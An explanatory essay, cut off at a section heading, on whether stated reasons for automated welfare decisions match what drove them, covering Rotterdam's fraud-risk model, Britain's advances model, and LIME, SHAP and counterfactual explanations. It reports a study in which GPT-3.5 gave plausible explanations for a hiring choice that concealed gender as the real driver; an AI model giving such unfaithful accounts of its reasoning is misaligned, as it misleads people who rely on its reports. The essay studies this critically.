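# Can the stated reasons for automated welfare decisions be trusted?

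## How an automated welfare decision is made and what counts as its reason

Public bodies in many countries use software to grant, refuse, cut, suspend and reclaim welfare benefits, and to select people for investigation. Some of this software only does the arithmetic set out in legislation. Some uses records of earlier claims to estimate how likely a new claim is to contain fraud or error. The OECD (2025) found in *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* that agencies used artificial intelligence mainly for client support, back-office work and fraud detection. Across 27 countries, 40 per cent of respondents thought that using AI to process and approve applications was good for the people who use these services.

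Claimants usually learn the outcome from a letter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that a form letter is often the only explanation a refused claimant gets. The stated reason is whatever the authority tells the claimant to explain the result. It may not match what produced the result, and the claimant has little means of telling. Whether it deserves trust depends on the kind of software used and on which of several meanings of "reason" is intended.

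### Rules, matches, scores and drafts

The simplest systems apply fixed eligibility rules. A household does not qualify for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, if its gross income is above the limit for its size. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) describe one such case from the state's appeal records in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. A person living alone in San Diego County had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance. The total of $2,678.41 was above the limit of $2,082.00, so the agency ended the benefit. Anyone with these figures can check the calculation, and income above the limit is both what produced the decision and the legal basis for it.

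Fixed rules can help claimants. In Catalonia, a system described in the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* collects income and household data from several public databases, checks whether people behind on their energy bills qualify for protected supply, and produces a pre-filled report. Before automation, by one estimate, more than half of eligible households missed out because the procedure was too complicated. The OECD warns that the data flows and legal requirements can still leave a household unable to understand the outcome. In May 2026, New Zealand's parliament widened the use of automated benefit decisions. According to the government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the change covers straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The government also notes that automated decision-making is not generative AI.

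Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person, such as the income a claimant declared and the income an employer reported, and picks out the differences. A mismatch does not show which record is wrong. In the United States, people who report slightly different incomes on applications for different programmes can lose benefits they qualify for, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

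To build a trained risk model, developers give a machine-learning program the details of past claims and what reviewers found. The program fits a formula that turns the details of a new claim into a risk score, which ranks how likely fraud, error or harm is. As with a fixed rule, the same details normally give the same score, but no legislator or official wrote the formula. A high score is evidence about similar claims rather than a finding about this claimant.

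Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft the text of a decision. Nevada's employment agency planned in 2026 to have a Google model draft rulings on unemployment appeals. A state official called a referee must approve each draft. During testing, the model sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some of the appeal documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director says that staff have fixed both faults. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) estimated that a referee would take three to five minutes to check each draft, while the agency later estimated ten to thirty. Checking time matters because the draft already includes reasons, and a hurried referee can more easily confirm that they read well than that they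 are right.

### One claim, from data to letter

In an invented example, a city pays a housing benefit to a shift worker whose pay changes from month to month and who moved to another flat in the spring. The city's benefit office takes some details from the application and others from tax records and the population register. Its risk model uses two of these details: whether the claimant's income is irregular and whether the claimant has recently moved.

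| Irregular income | Recent move | Risk score | Above the threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |

The threshold is the score above which the office flags a case, meaning that it selects the case for review or investigation. Flagging is separate from the decision on the benefit. The shift worker scores 0.8, so the office flags the claim and an official opens the file. Either factor alone adds 0.1 to the score, but both together add 0.6.

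Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a pipeline like this for advances, the early payments that people can request before their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The legal magazine Counsel dates the model to around 2022. According to the department's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the available evidence and approves or declines them. The claimant can appeal against that decision in the ordinary way. The Guardian's graphic *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) also shows that payment stops during the review and that the outcome goes back into the algorithm, so officials' findings affect whom the model flags later.

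DWP defends this approach in a fairness assessment also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It argues that it cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding full evidence from everyone before paying would burden every honest claimant. It reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, and that flagged requests that an official then approves take a median of one day longer. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases take, which is what matters to someone with no money in the first weeks of a claim.

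### Four things called "the reason"

In the invented city, the official compares the shift worker's payslips with their declared earnings, finds that the pay for May exceeded the income limit, and reduces the benefit. When the worker asks for the reason, the office could give any of four different answers in good faith.

The legal ground is the provision that permits the reduction, here the income limit. The drivers of the score are the facts or inputs that would have changed it if their values had been different. For this flag they are the irregular income and the recent move, since removing either one lowers the score to 0.3. The generated explanation is the account of the score that software produces, perhaps a line on the official's screen reading "irregular income". The official's own justification is the comparison of payslips with declared earnings.

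*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, distinguishes explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from justification, which gives reasons why it is acceptable. In this list, the drivers and the generated account of them belong to explanation, while the legal ground and the official's comparison belong to justification. Under the CalFresh income rule, the explanation and the justification coincide. When a risk model selects which files to open, these items can differ from one another in almost any combination.

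Suppose a clerk had entered a neighbour's change of address under the claimant's name. With the correct entry, the score would have been 0.3 and the model would not have sent the file to anyone. But the May payslip is still genuine, and the reduction still has a good legal ground. Or suppose the address is correct and the screen accurately lists both factors behind the score, but the official mistakes a March payslip for the one from May. The decision is then wrong even though the score was explained correctly. The official might also find a real overpayment but cite the wrong provision in the letter, an error of the kind Nevada's model made in testing. Or every part of the decision might be sound, but the software attributes the flag to a late form even though the model never received the form's date.

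Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested whether a computer could catch failures in the legal part. They took 50 CalFresh appeal cases and used a language model to translate the regulations and the agency's stated reasons into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compared the two. They created faulty cases by reversing each outcome, for example pairing a letter about excess income with an approval. The system classified about 98 per cent of cases correctly, but reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, so the result is weak evidence about the subtler errors in real letters. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also stress that a claimant may still be ineligible when the justification in their letter fails the test. The solver is given no information about what triggered a case, so a letter can pass even if its account of the flag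 is false.

In the British system, DWP deliberately separates the drivers of a decision from its justification. The employee who reviews a flagged advance is not given a risk rating or told that the model referred the case, and cases from a control group arrive alongside the high-risk ones. DWP presents this as a safeguard against human bias, which is reasonable because an employee who sees a high score may look for signs of guilt. However, the employee does not know the drivers, so if a claimant asks about the delay, the employee can answer truthfully about the evidence but cannot explain why the case was selected.

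### How a true and convincing reason can mislead

A faithful explanation accurately reports what drove the output. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness, and they point to studies in which people found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. They also note that an explanation can be faithful when the output is mistaken, in which case it shows how the mistake came about.

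*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that helped cause the decision, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. If the city tells the shift worker that it flagged the claim because of irregular income, the explanation is incomplete, since the move mattered just as much. If the city blames the late form, the explanation is unsound even if the form really was late, because the lateness did not affect the decision. A letter that cites the irregular income and the late form, but not the move, is both incomplete and unsound.

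Such omissions can be hard to spot from the text alone. Luo and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, compared two candidates for a nursing job across 100 trials. It preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and qualities the same, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited problem-solving skills in one version and age and experience in the other, but never gender. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only that version.

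The letter about irregular income works in the same way, although it is true that the income is irregular and helped to raise the score. A reader will naturally conclude that irregular income was enough, but the table shows that it was not. A colleague who works the same shifts but stayed in the same flat scores 0.3 and never hears from the office. The claimant will probably gather payslips, even if the mistake is in the address record and the income record is correct.

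*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that AI could replace boilerplate refusal letters with individual explanations much more cheaply than human writers could, and that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they understand the reasons. This would be a gain if the explanations gave the actual reasons for the decisions, but explanations that were merely plausible would lead people to accept decisions they could have overturned.

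How an office obtains its explanation also matters. The city's model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough that its structure shows how each input affects the score. The whole model fits in a four-row table. For a formula with hundreds of inputs, an office may use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. That method can misdescribe the model, and it needs a convention for dividing a joint effect, such as the jump to 0.8, between the inputs.

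Even a full list of the inputs that drove a decision may leave out the most important fact, that one of them is a proxy. A proxy is an input that stands in for another characteristic, as language skill can for ethnic origin. A recent move might stand in for youth, for renting, or for having just arrived in the country. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that deleting a protected characteristic from a model often doesn't remove its influence, because other inputs carry much of the same information. A letter could truthfully tell the shift worker that both the income and the move counted, without explaining why moving house should count against anyone.

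### What a person needs a reason for

Freiesleben and his co-authors write an automated decision as a comparison. Applied to a flag, it means that the office acts when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the details that the office has on record, p̂ for the model's estimate of the risk given those details, and τ for the threshold. Any of the three can be at fault, and each fault calls for different information.

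The record x̃ may be wrong, and the claimant can't correct it without knowing which values the office used. A claimant who learns that the file contains a change of address in April can show that the change was the neighbour's, and the score falls to 0.3.

The inference p̂ may be wrong even when the record is right. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that would cast doubt on it. One is information that was not among the model's inputs and that outweighs them, such as proof that the shift worker has reported every change in pay on time. The other is disagreement among equally good models. Developers could usually have trained many models on the same data with about the same accuracy, and these may give different answers about an individual. If six out of ten such models would flag the shift worker and four would not, at least four of the ten are wrong about this person,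 whichever answer is right. An office that happened to deploy one of the six therefore has little reason to trust the flag.

A claimant may instead dispute the rule. At a threshold of 0.25, the city would flag everyone with either factor, even though nothing about those people would have changed. Where to set the threshold, τ, depends on how many honest claimants an authority is willing to investigate for each fraud it finds. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disputes separately, as disagreements about the decision-maker's values. These disputes include objections to using a recent move as an input and to the income limit in the law. The claimant needs to know the threshold, the inputs and the legal authority for each. *Record Sufficiency* observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

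Correcting data, disputing an inference and disputing a rule are all forms of contestation, which means challenging a result as wrong or unlawful on the facts as they were. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different result in future. The usual aid to recourse is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change, such as "had your income been regular, we would not have flagged your claim". That statement is true for the shift worker, and so is the matching one about the move. Neither shows that the flag was a mistake, and neither is much use as advice, because few shift workers can choose a steady wage and nobody can undo a move.

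The main argument for disclosing less is that people who intend to cheat can also adapt. The DWP withholds the design and training data of its advances model under an exemption in freedom of information law. It is also testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department maintains that some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This concern is fair for factors that a fraudster can easily fake, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to show claimants their own address record.

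Assessing a particular system means finding out whether the stated reason matches the factors that drove the decision, who can check the match, and what the claimant can do with the reason. The checker might be the claimant, the official, a court, an outside researcher, or only the agency that built the model. The shift worker's letter cites only irregular income, which is a partial match, and nobody can check it without the table of scores. The worker can send in payslips, but they will not change the score of 0.8.

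## Rotterdam's welfare fraud score and what moved it

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 315 inputs, compared with two in the invented city's model. Outsiders know unusually well what moved the Rotterdam model's scores, because journalists obtained it and ran it themselves.

### How the city chose whom to check

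About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive *bijstand*, a benefit for people who cannot find work and no longer have unemployment insurance. Dutch municipalities must re-examine recipients from time to time. Rotterdam picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some by theme, such as all the men in one postcode. From 2017 it also used risk scores from a computer model. The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model with the city, which took over development in 2018. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of the city's investigations in 2019 began because of the model.

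The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and officials ranked everyone by it. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later analysed the model, the top tenth were liable to investigation, and the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year. The threshold was a rank rather than a fixed score, so a person could cross it because other people's scores had fallen. Some of those flagged only had to show bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and counted their toothbrushes. An official then decided whether to change the benefit.

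The city had evidence for using the model from a pilot described in its own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018). Officials checked 151 people with high scores and a control group. About 40 per cent of the checks on high scorers ended a benefit or led to a repayment claim, against 30 per cent in the control group. Officials ended 22 per cent of the high scorers' benefits and 9 per cent of the control group's. The project team expected 3,000 such checks to save about €2 million a year, and argued that better targeting would also spare honest recipients.

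Lighthouse Reports obtained a later internal evaluation in which the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". These judgements are compatible. Moving from 30 hits in a hundred to 40 is a real gain for an office planning thousands of checks, but it means little for the individual, since about six in ten of the high scorers in the pilot neither lost their benefit nor had to repay anything.

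### How 500 trees make one score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree puts up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person's record, and each route through the questions ends in a number. To build the model, a program first fits one tree to past cases. It fits the second tree to the errors that the first one leaves, the third to the errors that still remain, and so on. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees. To score a new person, the software adds up the 500 numbers and rescales the total:

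score = s(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀₀)

Here v₁ is the number from the first tree, v₂ is the number from the second, and s is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1.

The addition is simple, but the effect of any one input is complicated. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished, shows why with a simplified tree. An invented tree of the same kind first splits people by gender. It then scores women on whether they have children (+0.4 if so, −0.1 if not) and men on whether they have money problems (+0.3 if so, −0.2 if not).

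| Person | Value as a woman | Value as a man | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has children, no money problems | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| No children, has money problems | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Being a woman raises the total for one person and lowers it for another, so "gender" has no single effect that a letter could state. The trees in the real model contained up to 4,500 questions. An official also cannot pick out one tree as the reason for the score, because each tree corrects the ones before it, and a large positive number may only make up for an earlier number that was too low.

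Rotterdam's data scientists ranked the inputs by how much the model relied on them across all recipients. Age came first, followed by the number of people sharing the recipient's living costs, missed appointments, a count of "applying expertise" competencies, and contacts with the city about income. The ranking does not show which inputs put a particular person in the top tenth, or whether those inputs raised or lowered that person's score.

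### How reporters obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city first released the source code, the list of inputs, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the model file after about a year, when court action had become possible.

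The city refused to release the training data, the past cases from which the program had built the model, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with histograms of each input. The reporters opened the page's code and found the rows of data behind the charts, which covered 12,707 people but did not include names or phone numbers. The city later confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the data. The reporters kept it until publication, citing the public interest.

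The most detailed public account of a welfare risk model depends partly on an accident. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that the public waited six years from the model's launch for a full picture of it. By then the city had already stopped using the model, and the information came too late for people under investigation.

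### Scoring the same people twice

With the model and the data, the reporters could run two tests. The first compares the scores of real women and men in the data. If the women score higher, the cause may be their gender or something else that differs between the groups, such as age.

The second is a flip test. The reporters made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and left everything else as it was. They then scored both copies. For each person this gives

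effect of gender = p̂(woman, c) − p̂(man, c)

where p̂ is the model's score and c is the rest of that person's record. Since only one thing has changed, any difference shows that gender is a driver of that person's score. Lighthouse Reports calls the first comparison statistical parity and the second controlled statistical parity. The first belongs with the measures of fairness between groups that Amsterdam later tried to build into its own model.

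| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Flip test |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Women score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents' share of the high-risk group is almost 1.7 times their share of the data | With one child each, people are over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who passed 720 days ago |
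| Age | Scores fall as age rises | Age alone moves the average from 0.45 to 0.559 |

The two columns can differ a great deal. Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from characteristics that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship, and little came from parenthood itself. For gender, the comparison of real groups showed only about half of the penalty for being female, because women's other characteristics partly offset it. In the flip test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group.

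About 20 inputs concerned language, and many of them change together. When the reporters switched the whole set of Dutch-proficiency inputs from strong to poor, people became 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk. The model had no input for ethnicity or place of birth, but poor Dutch is a recognised proxy for both. People in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as others to be rated high-risk. That figure compares real groups, so it does not isolate the effect of financial difficulty.

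These findings don't show whether the higher scores were deserved. The city withheld the outcome of each past investigation, so the reporters could not check whether women or young people had broken the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about these groups. Flipping an input can also create an unlikely profile, such as a person over 60 with a toddler. To avoid outright contradictions, the reporters identified more than 130 links between inputs and changed linked inputs together. They also repeated the tests on artificial data built to resemble the real records, mostly with similar results. One exception came from comparing men and women without flipping anyone's gender. In the artificial data, men were slightly more likely to be rated high-risk, although the flip test still showed a penalty for women.

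### From single traits to whole profiles

No single trait explains most flags. To see how traits combine, the reporters started with the record of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed it step by step into the record of "Sara", an invented single mother. The highest-risk rank is 30,000, and people ranked above about 27,000 could expect an investigation.

| Change to the record | Places moved | Rank afterwards |
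|---|---|---|
| Typical man of 30 | – | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Unpaid bills pushed Sara past the cutoff, but they moved her rank less than any other change did. If the reporters had made the changes in another order, a different trait might have come last and looked decisive, and the effect of each change would probably have been different too. The ranks are also approximate, because the city did not supply everyone's scores. Lighthouse Reports instead simulated 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city provided.

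"Yusef", an invented migrant from Iraq, reached rank 28,746 from the same starting point. Speaking Arabic and not Dutch moved him 3,396 places, sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moved him 5,245, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects moved him 3,290. The reporters then combined the two profiles into a migrant mother and gave her traits to everyone in the dataset. More than 26 per cent were high-risk, over five times the share when everyone had the traits of a single Dutch man. Scores run higher in the training data than among recipients generally, so the reporters also tried an estimated real-world threshold, and nearly half of the migrant mothers were above it.

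A characteristic could change a real person's score by more than its average effect. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the model had flagged in 2021, typed her details into the reporters' reconstruction. She started from an average score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raised it to 0.4174, and 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre raised it above 0.4 again, and changing the gender from male to female raised it to 0.5123, apparently a much bigger jump than the average of almost 0.02. Her adult son and her divorce helped raise it to 0.643. The investigation of Ceelie had lasted more than five months, included questions about €150 that her brother had sent for her birthday, and found no wrongdoing.

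### Drivers that nobody intended

Some inputs affected scores for reasons that had little to do with what they appeared to record. One recorded the recipient's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city could not say what it meant. People with that code were over-represented in the high-risk group, while Dutch and Turkish speakers were under-represented. These groups may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores, so the code itself may not have caused the difference. But if it did raise someone's score, the city could not have told that person what fact about them was responsible.

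Caseworkers' remarks had a similar problem. The software converted any comment in certain fields to 1 and an empty field to 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same. People with weak Dutch received fewer comments on matters such as attitude, and for the migrant profile the missing comments raised the score slightly. Fifty-four of the inputs, or 17 per cent, came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, but the Pulitzer Center reports that the caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a risk score. Other inputs recorded how often someone had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

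The training data was a less visible influence on the score. Investigators had found some irregularity in about half of the past cases, but in only about 21 per cent of random checks. The sample was unrepresentative because it mixed random checks with tips and themed investigations. Suppose that 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women have an irregularity. A city that checks 100 men at random will find about 20 cases, but if it checks 100 women only after tips, and half the tips are right, it will find 50. A program that learns from these 200 files will treat being a woman as a sign of risk, although irregularities are equally common among men and women. Rotterdam would not say in detail how it had selected the people in its data, so this may or may not explain the gender effect.

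Age was the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, yet the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. Scores fell steadily with age, and there may have been enough cases to support that pattern among older people, but the model had very few cases to learn from below 27. A tree that splits only on whether someone is under 30 gives a 22-year-old the same number as a 29-year-old, whatever 22-year-olds actually do.

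The past cases also made no distinction between deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. A link between poor Dutch and irregularity might therefore be genuine without being evidence of dishonesty, since people who struggle with official letters will make more errors. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent commission convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit accepts that low literacy can indicate a risk of mistakes. The commission sees room for using it to offer people help, but rejects it as a criterion for strict checks. It would allow age and missed appointments as criteria, but rules out gender, postcode, number of children and free-text notes recorded only as present or absent.

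Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had suggested the same. The city had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly. It also defended the aim of the checks, saying that the sooner it notices an unreported change, the less a recipient has to pay back. The reporters had tested only the version in use in 2020 and 2021, but about 70 per cent of its inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 model.

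### What an honest letter could have said

The city did not tell recipients when a model had selected them. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that recipients could not get a clear view of the algorithm's part in their invitation. Oran, a Rotterdam resident who uses a pseudonym, fought a fraud accusation in court for three years before the city refunded him €6,000. He had to request his risk scores and waited five months for them. They were in the top 15 per cent, and his postcode, history of depression and caseworkers' assessments had contributed to them. But the files also showed that the city had investigated him as part of a selection of single men, and not because the model had picked him. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of his score would therefore not have explained why he was investigated.

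An honest letter would therefore have to begin with how the person was selected. El Aazani and colleagues tried to write the next sentence for Rotterdam's model, and the best they could do was to say how many trees, out of the total, had selected the person on age and how many on living arrangements. They judged this too complicated to be meaningful and thought it made an objection practically impossible. Even their sentence is a simplification, because each boosted tree only adds to or subtracts from the person's score. The researchers contrast this with a simple rule, under which the city could write that it chose someone because their age was between two limits and they had a certain type of household.

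They advise cities to use simpler models, which helps only if the list of inputs is also short. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that recipients could not understand even the simplest standard model if it had 315 inputs. They also used a search method to find counterfactual explanations for Rotterdam's model, and some of these changed up to 70 inputs at once.

The city could still have written to Sara that a computer model had ranked her in the top tenth, that nobody had reported her, and that most high scorers checked in the pilot had kept their benefit and owed nothing. The letter could have listed the details on file, so that she could correct a wrong number of children or ask what code 0 meant. The city could also have run a flip test on her record. By the reporters' figures, she would have stayed just below the line if she had been able to pay her bills. She might well have stayed below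 it if she had been a man, too. Dutch law forbids discrimination by gender, though in 2023 the courts were still considering how far that applied to the inputs of a risk model. A faithful letter, unlike a vaguer one about "a routine check", could therefore have given Sara grounds for a legal challenge.

After suspending the model, the city selected people at random while it worked on a successor. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes plans to train the new model only on randomly selected cases and to use "glass box" techniques, so that staff could better explain an individual's score. The assessment argues that a model trained this way is by definition more effective than random selection. That does not follow, because representative data removes one source of false patterns, but the inputs may still predict very little. The city also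 conceded that the new model, like the old one, would be hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident.

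## Software that explains a model after the fact

Nobody could work out the reason for a flag by reading the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model. An office can keep such a model and use separate software to produce a post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, and none of them needs access to the model's formula. The software feeds the model altered versions of a person's record and summarises how the score changes. Each method summarises the changes differently, so two methods can give different reasons for the same score.

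### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

The software turns the person's record into components that can be present or absent, such as "irregular income" and "recent move". It makes many copies of the record, switches off a random selection of components in each, and has the model score them all. Copies that stay close to the original get more weight. The software then fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few components. It chooses the formula g that minimises

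Σ π(z) · [p̂(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, p̂(z) is the model's score for it, g(z) is the simple formula's score, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the formula short. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

In the invented city, the model can give only four scores: 0.2 with neither factor, 0.3 with either one alone, and 0.8 with both. If LIME gives all four records equal weight, the best fit is

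g = 0.1 + 0.3 × irregular income + 0.3 × recent move

This formula gives the shift worker 0.7 instead of 0.8 and misses each of the other scores by 0.1. If the records most like the shift worker's count much more heavily, the record with neither factor hardly counts, and the formula's weight for each factor rises to almost 0.5. The formula is then right about the shift worker but gives a person with neither factor a risk of about −0.2. The effect size LIME reports therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

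A weighted sum of separate factors cannot reproduce a jump in a model's output that occurs only when two factors are present together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any simple formula to describe it faithfully, even for cases very similar to the one being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model and reporting the result to the user.

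With hundreds of inputs, the software can try only a random sample of the possible copies, so a second run may produce somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

### SHAP: dividing the score between the inputs

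Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the person's score and a starting score. The software switches the inputs one at a time from the values of a comparison person to the values of the person concerned. It does this in every possible order and averages the change that each input makes. For input i, the result is

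φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p̂(S ∪ {i}) − p̂(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and n is the number of inputs. p̂(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the person's own values and the rest have the comparison person's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half. Suppose the office compares the shift worker with someone who has neither factor and scores 0.2. If irregular income comes first, it adds 0.1 and the move then adds 0.5. If the move comes first, the amounts are the other way round. So each factor gets

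½ (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3

Now suppose the comparison person already has an irregular income and scores 0.3. Switching the income input changes nothing, because both people have the same value:

irregular income: ½ (0.3 − 0.3) + ½ (0.8 − 0.8) = 0

recent move: ½ (0.8 − 0.3) + ½ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5

| Comparison person | Starting score | Irregular income gets | Recent move gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
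| Neither factor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Irregular income only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Recent move only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three results follow the method correctly, but they would lead to different letters. If the office compared the shift worker with the person who has neither factor, it would write that irregular income and a recent move contributed equally to the score. If it compared the shift worker with the person who has an irregular income, it would write that the move raised the score and that income contributed nothing. The shift worker would then have no reason to check the income record, although a regular income would have lowered the score to 0.3. Irregular income did raise the score, so this second letter is incomplete even though the office calculated correctly. The letter would be accurate if the office wrote that the move set the shift worker apart from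 other people with irregular incomes.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a score among its inputs has three desirable properties. The contributions add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not shrink if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But they took as given what value an "absent" input should have. Once the office has chosen a comparison person to supply that value, there is one correct division, but the proof gives no rule for choosing that person.

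SHAP usually starts from the average score of a reference group. If half the group has neither factor and half has only irregular income, SHAP assigns 0.15 to the shift worker's income and 0.4 to the move. An office could gradually shift the emphasis from one factor to the other by changing the mix of people in the group. A common shortcut also treats the inputs as independent of each other, so the software can combine values that rarely occur together. The Rotterdam reporters had the same problem when they flipped inputs.

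### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. For a flag, the software looks for the record x′ that is closest to the person's own record x and would not have led to a flag:

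minimise distance(x, x′) subject to p̂(x′) ≤ τ

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing the score between inputs. Wachter and colleagues argue that a layperson can understand them without learning how the model works, and that the organisation can keep its formula secret. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

Either a regular income or no recent move would have lowered the shift worker's score to 0.3 and removed the flag, so both counterfactuals are true. The software returns one or the other depending on how its designers measure distance, and the designers cannot learn from the model whether a new flat is a bigger change than a new work schedule. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals can be true at once and often prefer to give people a varied set.

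The counterfactual also depends on the threshold. If the city lowered it from 0.5 to 0.25, neither change would be enough by itself, because a score of 0.3 would still be too high. The only true counterfactual would change both details, even though the model and the claimant's score would not have changed.

A counterfactual also describes only how the model behaves. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about what someone believes, since the belief itself may be wrong. The score would be lower if the claimant had not moved, but that does not show that people who move are more likely to misreport their income.

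### Finding errors during development

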